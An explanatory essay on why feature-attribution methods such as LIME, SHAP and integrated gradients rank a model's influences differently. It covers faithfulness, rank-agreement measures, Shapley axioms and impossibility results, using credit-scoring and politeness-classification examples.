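# Ranking the influences on an AI model's output: whether different rankings are equally valid

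## What a ranking of influences is, and how two rankings can differ

An explanation of a machine-learning model's output is often a ranked list. For example, when a bank's model turns down a loan application or a text classifier labels a comment as rude, the explanation lists the facts or words that affected the result, starting with the most influential. Researchers have built many procedures that produce such lists, and two procedures applied to the same output can rank the same items differently. Rankings can also differ between two people, or between two separately trained models that give the same answer. Each ranking often looks reasonable on its own.

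Hayati, Kang and Ungar (2021), in *Does BERT Learn as Humans Perceive?*, hired 622 crowd workers to read short texts and highlight the words that made each text seem polite, angry, joyful and so on. They also trained BERT, a widely used language model, to label the same styles, and used a method called integrated gradients to compute how much each word raised or lowered the model's score for a label. The workers and BERT both labelled one of the sentences polite. The workers highlighted "understand", "like" and "accept" as strong signs of politeness, but in the integrated gradients scores only "accept" counted towards "polite", and the other two counted towards "impolite". "Understand" and "like" are therefore at the top of the workers' ranking but below every neutral word in the integrated gradients ranking.

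Hayati and colleagues claim only that BERT and the workers differ, not that BERT is wrong and the workers are right. The difference could have several explanations. Perhaps integrated gradients misrepresented the model, which in fact treats "understand" as polite. Perhaps integrated gradients was accurate and the model learned an odd association in training (its F1 score for politeness, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, was 69.4, the lowest of the eight styles). Or perhaps the workers' highlights are an unreliable standard, since their average agreement was 73.2% on the style of a whole text but only 27.7% on single words.

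### From scores to a ranking

A model here is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. It takes an input and computes an output, which may be a label with a probability attached, a number, or the next word of a text. The output is called a prediction, even when it isn't about the future. An influence is anything that can affect the output and be ranked. An explanation method gives each influence a number, called an attribution score, and sorting the influences by score gives the ranking.

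Occlusion, the easiest method to follow, involves deleting one word, running the model again, and recording how far the output moved. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) measures the movement in the logit, the raw score for a class before the model converts it to a probability. LIME, another popular method, uses many altered copies of the text. According to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), LIME usually makes the copies by deleting words, gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original, and fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs on all of them. Each word's score is its coefficient in that formula.

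Gradient methods leave the text intact and compute how fast the output would change if the numbers that represent a word inside the model changed slightly. Integrated gradients adds up these rates of change along a straight path from a reference input, often a blank one, to the actual text. SHAP estimates Shapley values. An influence's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that influence is added, taken over all the orders in which the influences could be added.

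Scores can be positive or negative, so anyone ranking them must choose whether to count the sign. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) note in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that top features are typically ranked by the size of the score alone. In the politeness example, "understand" could then be near the top of both lists, with a positive score in one and a negative score in the other.

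Words are only one kind of influence. Krishna and colleagues also ranked seven facts about criminal defendants, such as age, number of prior crimes and length of stay in jail, by their influence on a prediction of reoffending, and patches of pixels by their influence on a photograph's label. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) ranks the words of two passages to find which passage a language model used for its answer. Internal components can be ranked too. *FIND* (2020) sorted the features inside a text classifier into three grades, based on the answers crowd workers gave after looking at word clouds for those features. Other methods rank training examples by how much the output would change if the model had been trained without them. The reasoning steps a language model writes before its answer can also be ranked.

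### Where a difference comes from

Two rankings may answer different questions, and then both can be right. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) delete words one at a time and measure the effect in two ways: on the next word that the model writes, and on the probability of its whole response. They warn that the two measurements are not interchangeable, because a word can have no effect on one next word and still matter to the response, or the reverse. The same goes for LIME and SHAP. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 said that the numbers from different methods are not directly comparable, since one method gives coefficients of a linear formula and the other gives shares of a predicted probability. Changing the reference input also changes the question, for example from "Why this output, compared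 with a blank text?" to "Why this output, compared with a typical text?"

Rankings can also differ because of estimation error. LIME normally draws its altered copies at random, so two runs can give different orders, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* mentions its documented instability across repeated runs. Integrated gradients isn't random, but a computer has to approximate its smooth path with a finite number of steps. *Reading Why* (Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak, 2026) measured the effect of this approximation in a small standard language model on 200 pairs of sentences. With 256 steps, the scores missed the total they should add up to by a median of 0.1. With 4,096 steps, the error fell to 10⁻⁷, and 94% of the top three words stayed the same. The other 6% changed only because the approximation did.

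More computation fixes only that problem. Tongloy and colleagues also built a model for which a finite sum gives the integral exactly, once they hold certain divisors in the model fixed. The words' scores then add up to the right total to within 10⁻¹³. Deleting the word with the highest exact score changed this model's answer in 44% of sentence pairs, while in 53% of pairs there was some word whose deletion would have changed it. A cruder gradient score did about as well (43%), and ranking words by the effect of deleting each one did better. In their words, "Exactness buys the sum, not the best ranking." The exact scores measure the words' contributions along a path from a blank input, which can differ from the effects of deleting them.

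Two rankings may come from different models. Many models can predict about equally well on the same task while relying on different parts of the input; a set of models with near-equal performance is called a Rashomon set. *DMDIntel* (2026) compares word rankings for two small language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Under a scoring method based on principal component analysis, the top words for a negative sentence differed substantially between the models. Under the paper's own method, the top five words for a hate-speech sentence were nearly identical. These are selected examples, and they don't establish which method is right, because a faithful method must give different rankings if the two models process a sentence differently.

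People differ too, and one person can produce more than one ranking. de Langis and Kang (2022), in *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles from Eye Tracking*, recorded the eye movements of 20 readers and compared them with words that annotators had highlighted. In "Thank you for removing...", the annotators highlighted only "thank you", while the readers' eyes also rested on "removing". Instructions also affect the result. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, the score of integrated gradients against human annotations ranges from 0.34 to 0.47 depending on how the annotators' task was set up.

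The politeness example involves several of these. The workers reported what made them think a text was polite, and integrated gradients measured how BERT's output builds up from a blank input, so there was little reason to expect the two lists to match.

### Faithful, stable and plausible

Complaints about a ranking tend to mix up faithfulness, plausibility and stability, though a ranking can have any one of these without the others. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes the first two. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people, whether or not it is accurate. A ranking is stable if it stays the same, or nearly so, when someone reruns the method, slightly alters the input or retrains the model.

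A ranking can be faithful without being plausible, as an example from Jiang and colleagues shows. At one point in their model's written reasoning, the most probable next word was "complete", at 14.4%. Deleting an earlier "and" lowered that to 8.5%, and "significant", at 12.1%, became the most probable. A ranking by effect on the next word therefore has to place "and" high, though hardly anybody would accept it as a reason. The researchers tested this impression on 150 words that changed the next word when deleted but that the model, when asked, had called irrelevant. Human annotators rated 87% of them superfluous to the reasoning step, but the exact figure deserves little weight because the annotators were three of the co-authors and each word got only one label. Such a ranking may also be unstable. The two leading candidates were only 2.3 percentage points apart, so a small edit elsewhere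 in the text can change which one is more probable, and therefore which words determine the result.

A ranking can be stable without being faithful or plausible. Alphabetical order, for example, is the same on every run and for every retrained model, but it is unrelated to how any of those models work and would convince no one. A more plausible example comes from experiments by Tongloy and colleagues on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Rankings based on a word's position in the text, which use no model, matched the words annotators highlighted more closely than the scores computed for either of the language models they compared. These position rankings are perfectly stable and fairly plausible, but they could be faithful to a model only by luck, because they are computed without it.

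Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the model at the right moments and do better at their task, even though the highlighted words were picked at random and had no part in the output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human approval nor users' success at a task should count as evidence of faithfulness. To illustrate the harm, they describe a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

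The relationship between faithfulness and stability is less settled. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the literature assumes a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if its rankings change between near-identical inputs with near-identical outputs. A parallel assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason alike, which would make any method that gives them different rankings unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe these assumptions without endorsing them, and the assumptions are open to doubt. For example, if one program multiplies by repeated addition and another looks up the product in a table, they give the same answers, but accurate accounts of how they work will differ.

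They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will misdescribe what the model did for some inputs, and someone who looks hard enough can always find such an input. They would rather assess how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Two conflicting rankings can then both be faithful to some extent, and one can be more faithful than the other.

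### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Two rankings can disagree in several ways, and there is a measure for each. When Krishna and colleagues asked 25 data scientists what they counted as disagreement, 21 cited differences in which features were at the top, 18 cited differences in the order of the top features, and 16 cited differences in the relative order of particular features they cared about, such as salary and credit score. The measures below follow those answers, except for Kendall's tau, which was used in an earlier comparison of explanation methods.

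Suppose two rankings order the same five influences as a, b, c, d, e and as b, a, c, e, d. The second ranking swaps the first two influences and the last two.

Top-k overlap is the number of items that the two top-k lists share, divided by k. For k = 3, both lists contain a, b and c, so the overlap is 3/3 = 1. Same-position agreement is the number of items that hold the same place in both top-k lists, divided by k. Here c is third in both lists, but a and b have traded places, so the agreement is 1/3.

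Spearman correlation uses the whole order. It equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items, d is the difference between an item's two ranks, and the sum is over all items. Between a b c d e and b a c e d, four items move by one place and c doesn't move, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Squaring the differences gives long moves more weight. The order b c d e a, which moves a from first to last and every other item up one place, has a correlation of 0 with a b c d e.

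Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs that both rankings put in the same order. Five items make ten pairs, and only (a, b) and (d, e) are reversed, so the agreement is 8/10 = 0.8. Kendall's tau is the number of matching pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs: (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise agreement minus one, so it holds the same information on a different scale.

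| Measure, against a b c d e | b a c e d | e d c b a (full reversal) | A random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| Same-position agreement, top 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.8 | −1 | 0 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.6 | −1 | 0 |

The same pair of rankings shows perfect, rather good or poor agreement, depending on the measure. Same-position agreement in the top three is the same for two small swaps as for a complete reversal, because c stays in the middle either way. The two values of 0.8 also mean different things, since a random order would average 0 on one scale and 0.5 on the other.

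The choice of k matters as much. In the example, the top-k overlap is 0, 1, 1, 0.75 and 1 as k goes from one to five. Overlap also varies with k in real data. *PLEX* (2025) compares its own method with LIME on an emotion-detection task. The two methods pick the same top word nearly 80% of the time, but their overlap falls to 55% for the top two words and around 50% for the top three, then rises. *PLEX* interprets the rise as a sign that the methods converge on the broader set of important words. Some of the rise would happen anyway, because the overlap must reach 100% once k covers every word in the sentence.

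Some researchers adjust the measure of agreement to suit the scores. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) compares SHAP values with contributions that people assigned. It uses a rank correlation that gives extra weight to the top and bottom of the list, because SHAP typically returns a few large values and many small ones. This weighting is sensible, but it means the result cannot be compared directly with an ordinary Spearman correlation.

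An agreement figure should also be compared with the level expected by chance. De Langis and Kang scored text by eye movements, integrated gradients and human highlighting, and marked the stretches that scored above the median on each measure. They calculated the overlap between two sets by dividing the text in both by the text in either. The overlap between eye movements and each of the other two measures was 0.26 to 0.31, and the overlap among all three was 0.05 to 0.06. If each set held half of the text, sets picked at random would overlap by about 0.33 in pairs and 0.14 for all three. The observed overlap is therefore no evidence of a shared order, and most of the correlations between the underlying scores were near zero.

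Tau is easier to interpret. In a user study in *RankSHAP* (2024), participants saw an explanation of a search result and ranked five documents by importance. Those who saw the same explanation had an average tau of 0.65 with one another, which means they put a little over eight in ten pairs of documents in the same order. The orders a b c d e and b a c e d agree about that much.

Ties complicate comparisons between rankings. In the politeness data, three workers each gave a word −1, 0 or 1. The average of three marks can take only seven values, so any sentence with more than seven different words must contain ties. A measure that requires a strict order will impose one that the data don't support. Human highlights are better described as a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs undecided.

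### Four views of conflicting rankings

On one view, only one ranking is correct. The model produced its output in one particular way, so when two rankings conflict, at least one of them is wrong.

A rival view is that different rankings can both be correct because they measure different things. One method measures the effect of deleting a word, for example, while another measures the difference from a blank text.

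Others keep only the part of the order that all the rankings share. If every ranking puts a above d, they accept that a ranks above d, and they leave undecided any pair on which the rankings conflict. A data scientist expressed a similar view to Krishna and colleagues, saying that explanations should at least agree on which features matter most and in what order.

Some people also think a ranking is the wrong form of explanation. A ranked list treats each influence as a separate contributor, but "not" and "good" in "not good" have a joint effect (an interaction) that belongs to neither word alone. Jacovi and Goldberg record the assumption of separate contributions without endorsing it.

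## Mathematical results: why scoring rules order the same influences differently

Joint effects like that of "not" and "good" also occur in credit scoring. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a loan applicant with four risk factors: a short credit history, high utilization (using most of their available credit), a delinquency (a missed payment) and recent inquiries (credit checks by other lenders). The model outputs the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default. Delinquency adds 3 to the log-odds and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the application. Short history and high utilization add 4 when both are present, but neither adds anything without the other.

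### Three scoring rules for one application

Let N be the set of all n influences, and let v(S) be the output when the influences in a set S keep their actual values and all others take their values from the reference input. The reference input here is an applicant with none of the four marks. Measured from that applicant's log-odds, v(∅) = 0 and v(N) = 9.5. Three common rules for scoring an influence i are:

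- Remove-one: v(N) − v(N∖{i}), the drop in the output when i alone goes.
- Add-one: v({i}) − v(∅), the rise when i alone arrives.
- Shapley: Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S∪{i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that don't contain i. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Removing short history from the full application lowers the log-odds by 4, because the penalty applies only when both factors are present. Adding it to the reference applicant changes nothing. Its Shapley value is 2, because it adds 4 in the half of all orders where utilization comes first and 0 in the other half.

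In a modified model, either factor alone triggers the full penalty of 4, and having both adds nothing more. The application still totals 9.5.

| Model and rule | History | Utilization | Delinquency | Inquiries | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed: remove-one | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Both needed: add-one | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Both needed: Shapley | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Either enough: remove-one | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
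| Either enough: add-one | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Either enough: Shapley | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |

Shanklin and colleagues give the remove-one and Shapley figures for the first model, and note that remove-one credits neither factor in the second model. The other entries follow from the formulas.

These figures are all correct, yet history and utilization rank at the top under one rule and at the bottom under another. Shanklin and colleagues show why this matters to the applicant. If a lender may name only two reasons and picks them by Shapley value, it names delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either history or utilization would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the utilization figure were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it. This seems to favour remove-one, but in the second model a penalty of 4 certainly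 counts against the applicant, and remove-one assigns it to no factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the applicant's interest is a reason to doubt the Shapley order but doesn't supply a rule to replace it.

The Shapley values are the same for both models. Suppose each of the two factors adds an amount a on its own and the two together add 4. Each factor's add-one score is then a, its remove-one score is 4 − a, and its Shapley value is the average of these scores, which is 2 for any a. The first model has a = 0 and the second has a = 4. A model with no interaction between the factors has a = 2, so it has the same Shapley values too.

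### Output, reference input and removal

Before applying any scoring rule, a user must decide which output to explain, what to compare the input with, and what it means to remove an influence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of scoring methods, concludes that every method depends on such assumptions and that a ranking has meaning only relative to them.

Changing the output can reorder the list, even when it looks like only a change of units. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compare Shapley values for the probability, the log-odds and the accept-or-reject decision of one simple model, and find that the three can differ in the signs of the scores and in the most important feature. The same happens in the credit example. Suppose both factors are needed for the penalty, the reference applicant has log-odds of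 −6 (about a 0.25% chance of default), and the lender denies credit when the log-odds are above 0. The applicant then has log-odds of 3.5, a 97% chance of default, so the lender denies credit.

| Shapley values for | History | Utilization | Delinquency | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Probability (percentage points) | 26.4 | 26.4 | 24.4 | 19.6 |
| Denial (1) or approval (0) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

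History and utilization move from joint last to joint first when the output is measured as a probability instead of as log-odds, even though the model, applicant, reference input and scoring rule stay the same. The probability hardly changes when the log-odds are very low but rises steeply when they are near 0, so a jump of 4 in the log-odds has a disproportionate effect on the probability if it tends to occur in that steep range.

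Changing the reference input has equally large effects. If the reference applicant also has a short history, then history is the same in both applications and scores 0, while utilization gets the whole 4. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) see this as useful flexibility in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. A lender could choose a reference applicant of the same age as the real one, so that the explanation leaves out age and covers only what the applicant could change. They admit that this flexibility also burdens the user with a choice, and that sometimes no reference input is clearly better than another.

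When the reference is a population of inputs, values can be removed in more than one way. Interventional removal replaces the removed values with values drawn from the population, regardless of the remaining values. Conditional removal averages the output over only the members of the population that share the remaining values. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two methods agree only when the features are statistically independent.

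Interventional and conditional removal can give very different scores, as an example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows. A model computes y² and ignores its other input, x. In a very few cases in the data, x and y are both 5. In all other cases, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2. The model's output is 25 in the rare cases and about 2.5 on average. For a rare case, interventional removal gives y a score of 22.5 and x a score of 0. Conditional removal gives each a score of 11.25, because y is always 5 when x is 5. Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes. The model used three of ten features, and conditional removal gave non-zero scores to the seven it ignored.

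For someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature, such a score is a false alarm, and this is the main argument for interventional removal. However, interventional removal feeds the model combinations that never occur, such as x = 5 with y = 1, and the model's output for them may mean little. Conditional removal uses realistic inputs, but it can't separate the features if none of the applicant's exact values occurs elsewhere in the data. Whichever feature comes first then identifies the applicant completely and is given all the credit, so every feature gets the same score when averaged over all orders. Sundararajan and Najmi note that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data would therefore tie body mass index with sex. Treating near-matches as matches removes the tie, but the scores then depend on how close two values must be to count as a match. Interventional removal seems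 to measure what the program does with a value, while conditional removal seems to measure what an observer can learn about the output from that value.

### The case for one correct division

Someone who accepts an output, a reference input and a meaning of removal still has to divide the interactions, and here mathematics offers an argument that only one division is acceptable. It rests on four requirements, or axioms, which *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) lists as follows:

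- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two influences that always add the same amount get the same score.
- Dummy: an influence that never adds anything scores 0.
- Linearity: if the output is the sum of two models' outputs, each influence's score is the sum of its scores for the two models.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) presents the proof using all-or-nothing games, whose value is 1 if every player in a certain set is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the set get 0 by the dummy axiom, players inside it get equal scores by symmetry, and the scores add up to 1 by efficiency, so each of the k players in the set must get 1/k. Every other game is a weighted sum of all-or-nothing games, so linearity determines its scores too.

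The credit model is already in this form. It is 4 times the all-or-nothing game of history and utilization, plus 3 times the game of delinquency alone, plus 2.5 times the game of inquiries alone. This gives history 2, utilization 2, delinquency 3 and inquiries 2.5. If either history or utilization is enough to trigger the penalty, the penalty equals 4 times the game of history alone, plus 4 times the game of utilization alone, minus 4 times the game of both. History then gets 4 − 2 = 2 again.

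This is a serious argument that one order is correct, because each axiom is hard to reject on its own and any rule that gives different scores violates at least one of them. A dispute between two rules therefore need not be left unresolved. Remove-one, for instance, violates efficiency. Its scores for the first credit model add up to 13.5 when there is only 9.5 to explain, because it counts the 4 twice.

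But efficiency is a requirement on shares, and a ranking doesn't have to consist of shares. Remove-one and add-one both satisfy the other three axioms. The Shapley value comes from the study of how to divide a joint cost or gain, where the shares must add up to the total. An applicant who asks which single correction would help most isn't dividing a total, so the answer isn't wrong just because two corrections would each remove the same 4.

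Symmetry can also be disputed, and the uniqueness result fails without it. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the product of three yes-or-no features, all set to "yes". Always adding the features in the same order gives all the credit to the third, yet this rule satisfies the requirements that an influential earlier paper on SHAP claimed only the Shapley value could satisfy. In the credit model, a fixed order with history first would give utilization 4 and history 0. Such a rule looks arbitrary unless there is a reason for the order. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues that the four axioms are too restrictive for many explanations, and proposes scores that use knowledge about which features cause which.

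### What the axioms leave undecided

The larger difficulty is that the theorem applies only once v is given. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness under four similar properties, starting with a model, an input and a fixed function that turns every pattern of present and absent features into an input for the model. Choosing that function amounts to choosing what it means to remove a feature, and the four properties don't determine that choice. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the many versions of v in use give such different results that the uniqueness theorem is "meaningless" as a justification for any one of them. Their criticism holds against the claim that a model has one correct set of Shapley values, but it is too strong if it means that the theorem settles nothing, since the theorem does rule out other divisions of the same v.

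Sundararajan and Najmi then look for axioms about the model itself instead of v, and prove a uniqueness theorem for each of two methods. Baseline Shapley is the Shapley value with a single reference input. Integrated gradients extends Shapley's idea to features that can change by degrees. Both methods satisfy linearity, dummy, symmetry and a requirement that the scores don't depend on the choice of units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. Baseline Shapley is the only method that also satisfies demand monotonicity, which means that if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its score. Integrated gradients is the only one that also satisfies proportionality, which means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference input is zero, the scores are proportional to the features' values.

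For the function (x₁ + x₂)³, with x₁ = 5, x₂ = 1 and a reference input of zero, integrated gradients gives 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, a ratio of 5 to 1. Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Both methods rank x₁ first here, but they can disagree. For the function x₁x₂² + 0.1x₁, with both features at 1 and the same reference input, Baseline Shapley gives 0.6 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂, while integrated gradients gives 0.43 to x₁ and 0.67 to x₂. Preferring one of these orders means preferring one method's axiom to the other's, and neither axiom is obviously about faithfulness.

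Methods such as LIME score influences by fitting a simple model around the input, rather than by dividing a total, so the scores depend on the size of the region the fit covers. Take the model a + b³, explained at a = b = 0. A linear fit to evenly spread values between −0.5 and 0.5 gives a coefficient of 1 to a and 0.15 to b. If the values range from −2 to 2, the coefficients are 1 and 2.4, and b ranks first.

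Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju prove in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) that this applies to every choice of neighbourhood. Let d be the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any formula of the chosen simple kind can achieve. For any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst error is at least d. The proof assumes nothing about the form of the model. If the model and the explanations are both linear, d is 0 and the theorem places no limit on accuracy. For any model, an explanation can still be accurate in the neighbourhood that the user cares about, but the user has to specify that neighbourhood.

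### What a score allows a user to infer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large family of methods, a high score does not in general show that changing the feature would change the output, though many people read it that way. The methods in this family are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the reference inputs. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if it scores each feature on its own function when the model is a plain sum of one-feature functions. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

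The idea behind the proof is easiest to see in a model with one feature, income. Under completeness, income's score equals the output for this applicant minus the average output over the reference inputs. Changing the model's outputs only at reference incomes far from the applicant's can shift that average, and therefore the score, to any value. The answer to "Would a slightly higher income help?" stays the same, because the model hasn't changed near the applicant's income.

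The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary in an interval around its actual value, and some of the reference inputs must lie in that interval but outside the small neighbourhood the question is about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this second assumption. For any possible score and any possible behaviour near the input, the class then contains a model with both. It therefore contains two models in which income has the same score, but raising income helps in one and hurts in the other.

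Bilodeau and colleagues express the consequence as a limit on tests that answer a yes-or-no question about the model from the scores alone. A test's sensitivity is its lowest probability of a correct answer across all models where the answer is yes, and its specificity is the lowest such probability across all models where the answer is no. For complete and linear methods, the two can't add up to more than 1, which a user can reach by ignoring the scores and flipping a coin.

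This is a worst-case result over a class of models, so it doesn't establish that SHAP misleads about any particular trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and tested how well each method could tell whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed gradient method sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

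For a linear model, every method Bilodeau and colleagues consider still recovers the right behaviour. For small enough changes to a feature, the plain gradient is a perfect test of sensitivity. Anyone who can run the model can also skip the scores and try the changes directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs detect sensitivity with no false alarms and a success rate above 90%. Knowledge about the model can also make a local explanation informative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if the model could be any polynomial, a gradient at one point gives no information about the output elsewhere, because some polynomial fits that gradient along with any outputs at other points. If the model's gradients are known to be bounded and to change smoothly, the same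 gradient narrows down the possible outputs elsewhere.

SHAP and integrated gradients both meet the theorem's two requirements, and the theorem is about what can be inferred from one feature's score, not about whether two rankings agree. A SHAP ranking can rank shares accurately and still be a poor guide to what would happen if the applicant earned a little more. Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they summarize it as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, so that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. A separate theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does concern rankings, across near-equal models.

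### Irrelevant features near the top

Huang and Marques-Silva raise a different objection to Shapley values, which is that these values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. Their argument depends on a strict definition of relevance. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2024) defines the sets of features used in that definition. A set of features is sufficient if the outcome stays the same however all the other features change. A sufficient set is an explanation if no smaller part of it is sufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one explanation.

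*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a small decision tree with four features, in which the only irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value in absolute size. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes-or-no features, there are functions for which Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. Neither result establishes how common such functions are, and the second paper leaves that for future research. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) counts misranked cases in several datasets. It reports that Shapley values are more trustworthy on one dataset, because nearly all its features are relevant and the only irrelevant one scores below several others.

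A made-up lending rule shows how the misranking happens. The lender approves anyone without a past default, and approves people with a past default only if they have a job, savings and a guarantor. One applicant has a past default, a job, savings and a guarantor, and gets the loan. The only explanation in the strict sense is {job, savings, guarantor}, because those three guarantee approval with or without a past default. Past default is therefore irrelevant. Yet if every combination of the four features is equally common, past default has a Shapley value of −0.27 and the other three have 0.23 each, so the irrelevant feature ranks first by absolute value.

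It isn't clear that the Shapley value is wrong here. A past default does make approval much less likely than it is for an average applicant, and the negative score reflects this. The three other features then outweigh it. The strict definition counts a feature as relevant only if it helps guarantee this outcome for this applicant, and the default does not. So the examples prove that a Shapley ranking is not a ranking by relevance in this sense, and that anyone who reads it as one will be misled about which features are relevant. They refute Shapley values as explanations only if one already accepts this definition of relevance as the standard.

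Adopting the standard doesn't lead to a single ranking either. Biradar and colleagues turn explanations into scores in three ways. The first counts the explanations that contain a feature, the second does the same but gives smaller explanations more weight, and the third takes one divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the feature. In their example, a loan is approved on any of three grounds: age together with an educational purpose, a good credit score, or a large bank balance. If all three apply, simple counting ties the four features, while the other two methods give credit score and balance 1 each and age and purpose 1/2 each. Biradar and colleagues prove that each method is the only one that satisfies its own set of axioms.

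### Causes without separate shares

These disputes assume that a joint effect has a correct division. The geneticist Richard Lewontin questioned this in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), which deals with attempts to say how much of a trait is due to genes and how much to environment. If two people build a wall by each laying bricks, their contributions can be measured by counting bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, their contributions can't be measured this way, and comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would be absurd. Lewontin also stressed that the statistical shares researchers calculate depend on the range of genes and environments in the population they study. A Shapley value depends on its reference population in much the same way.

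In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished joint causes that have separate shares from those that may not. When gravity and an electric force both act on a particle, each contributes a component to the acceleration that doesn't depend on the other force. When a plant's height depends on how its genes respond to fertilizer, one can ask whether each cause made a difference, but there may be no fact about how much of a single plant's height each one produced.

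In the credit model, delinquency and inquiries behave like Sober's forces. Each adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so it is correct to rank delinquency above inquiries, and all six rows of the first table have them in that order. History and utilization interact, like mortar and bricks. Giving each a Shapley value of 2 is a fair way to divide their joint effect of 4, but if Lewontin and Sober are right, 2 is not an amount that history itself contributed. A defender of Shapley values can accept this and call the equal split a convention, but then the ranking depends on that convention, because history falls below delinquency only when the joint effect is split equally. On Lewontin and Sober's view, the ranking should be a partial order, with delinquency above inquiries and the joint effect of history and utilization listed separately.

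### Sets of changes instead of a ranking

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, propose replacing the ranking with a list of the sets of features that, if changed, would have reversed the decision. A set qualifies if moving all of its features to their reference values changes the decision, and moving only some of them doesn't. One decision can have several such sets.

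The lender denies the applicant with log-odds of 3.5 because the limit is 0. If the penalty requires both history and utilization, three minimal sets of fixes would reverse the denial: history alone, utilization alone, or delinquency and inquiries together. If either factor triggers the penalty, there are two: history and utilization together, or delinquency and inquiries together. The applicant can see from these sets whether fixing one factor is enough. The sets also distinguish the two models, which have identical Shapley values for the log-odds.

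Computing Shapley values for the denial itself would also distinguish these two models, but Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct three decision rules under which the same three features always score 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Under one rule, reversing the decision requires changing the first two features together. Under another, changing either of them is enough. Under the third, changing any one of the three features reverses the decision, including the one that scored 0. That feature scores 0 because its positive and negative effects in different orders cancel out.

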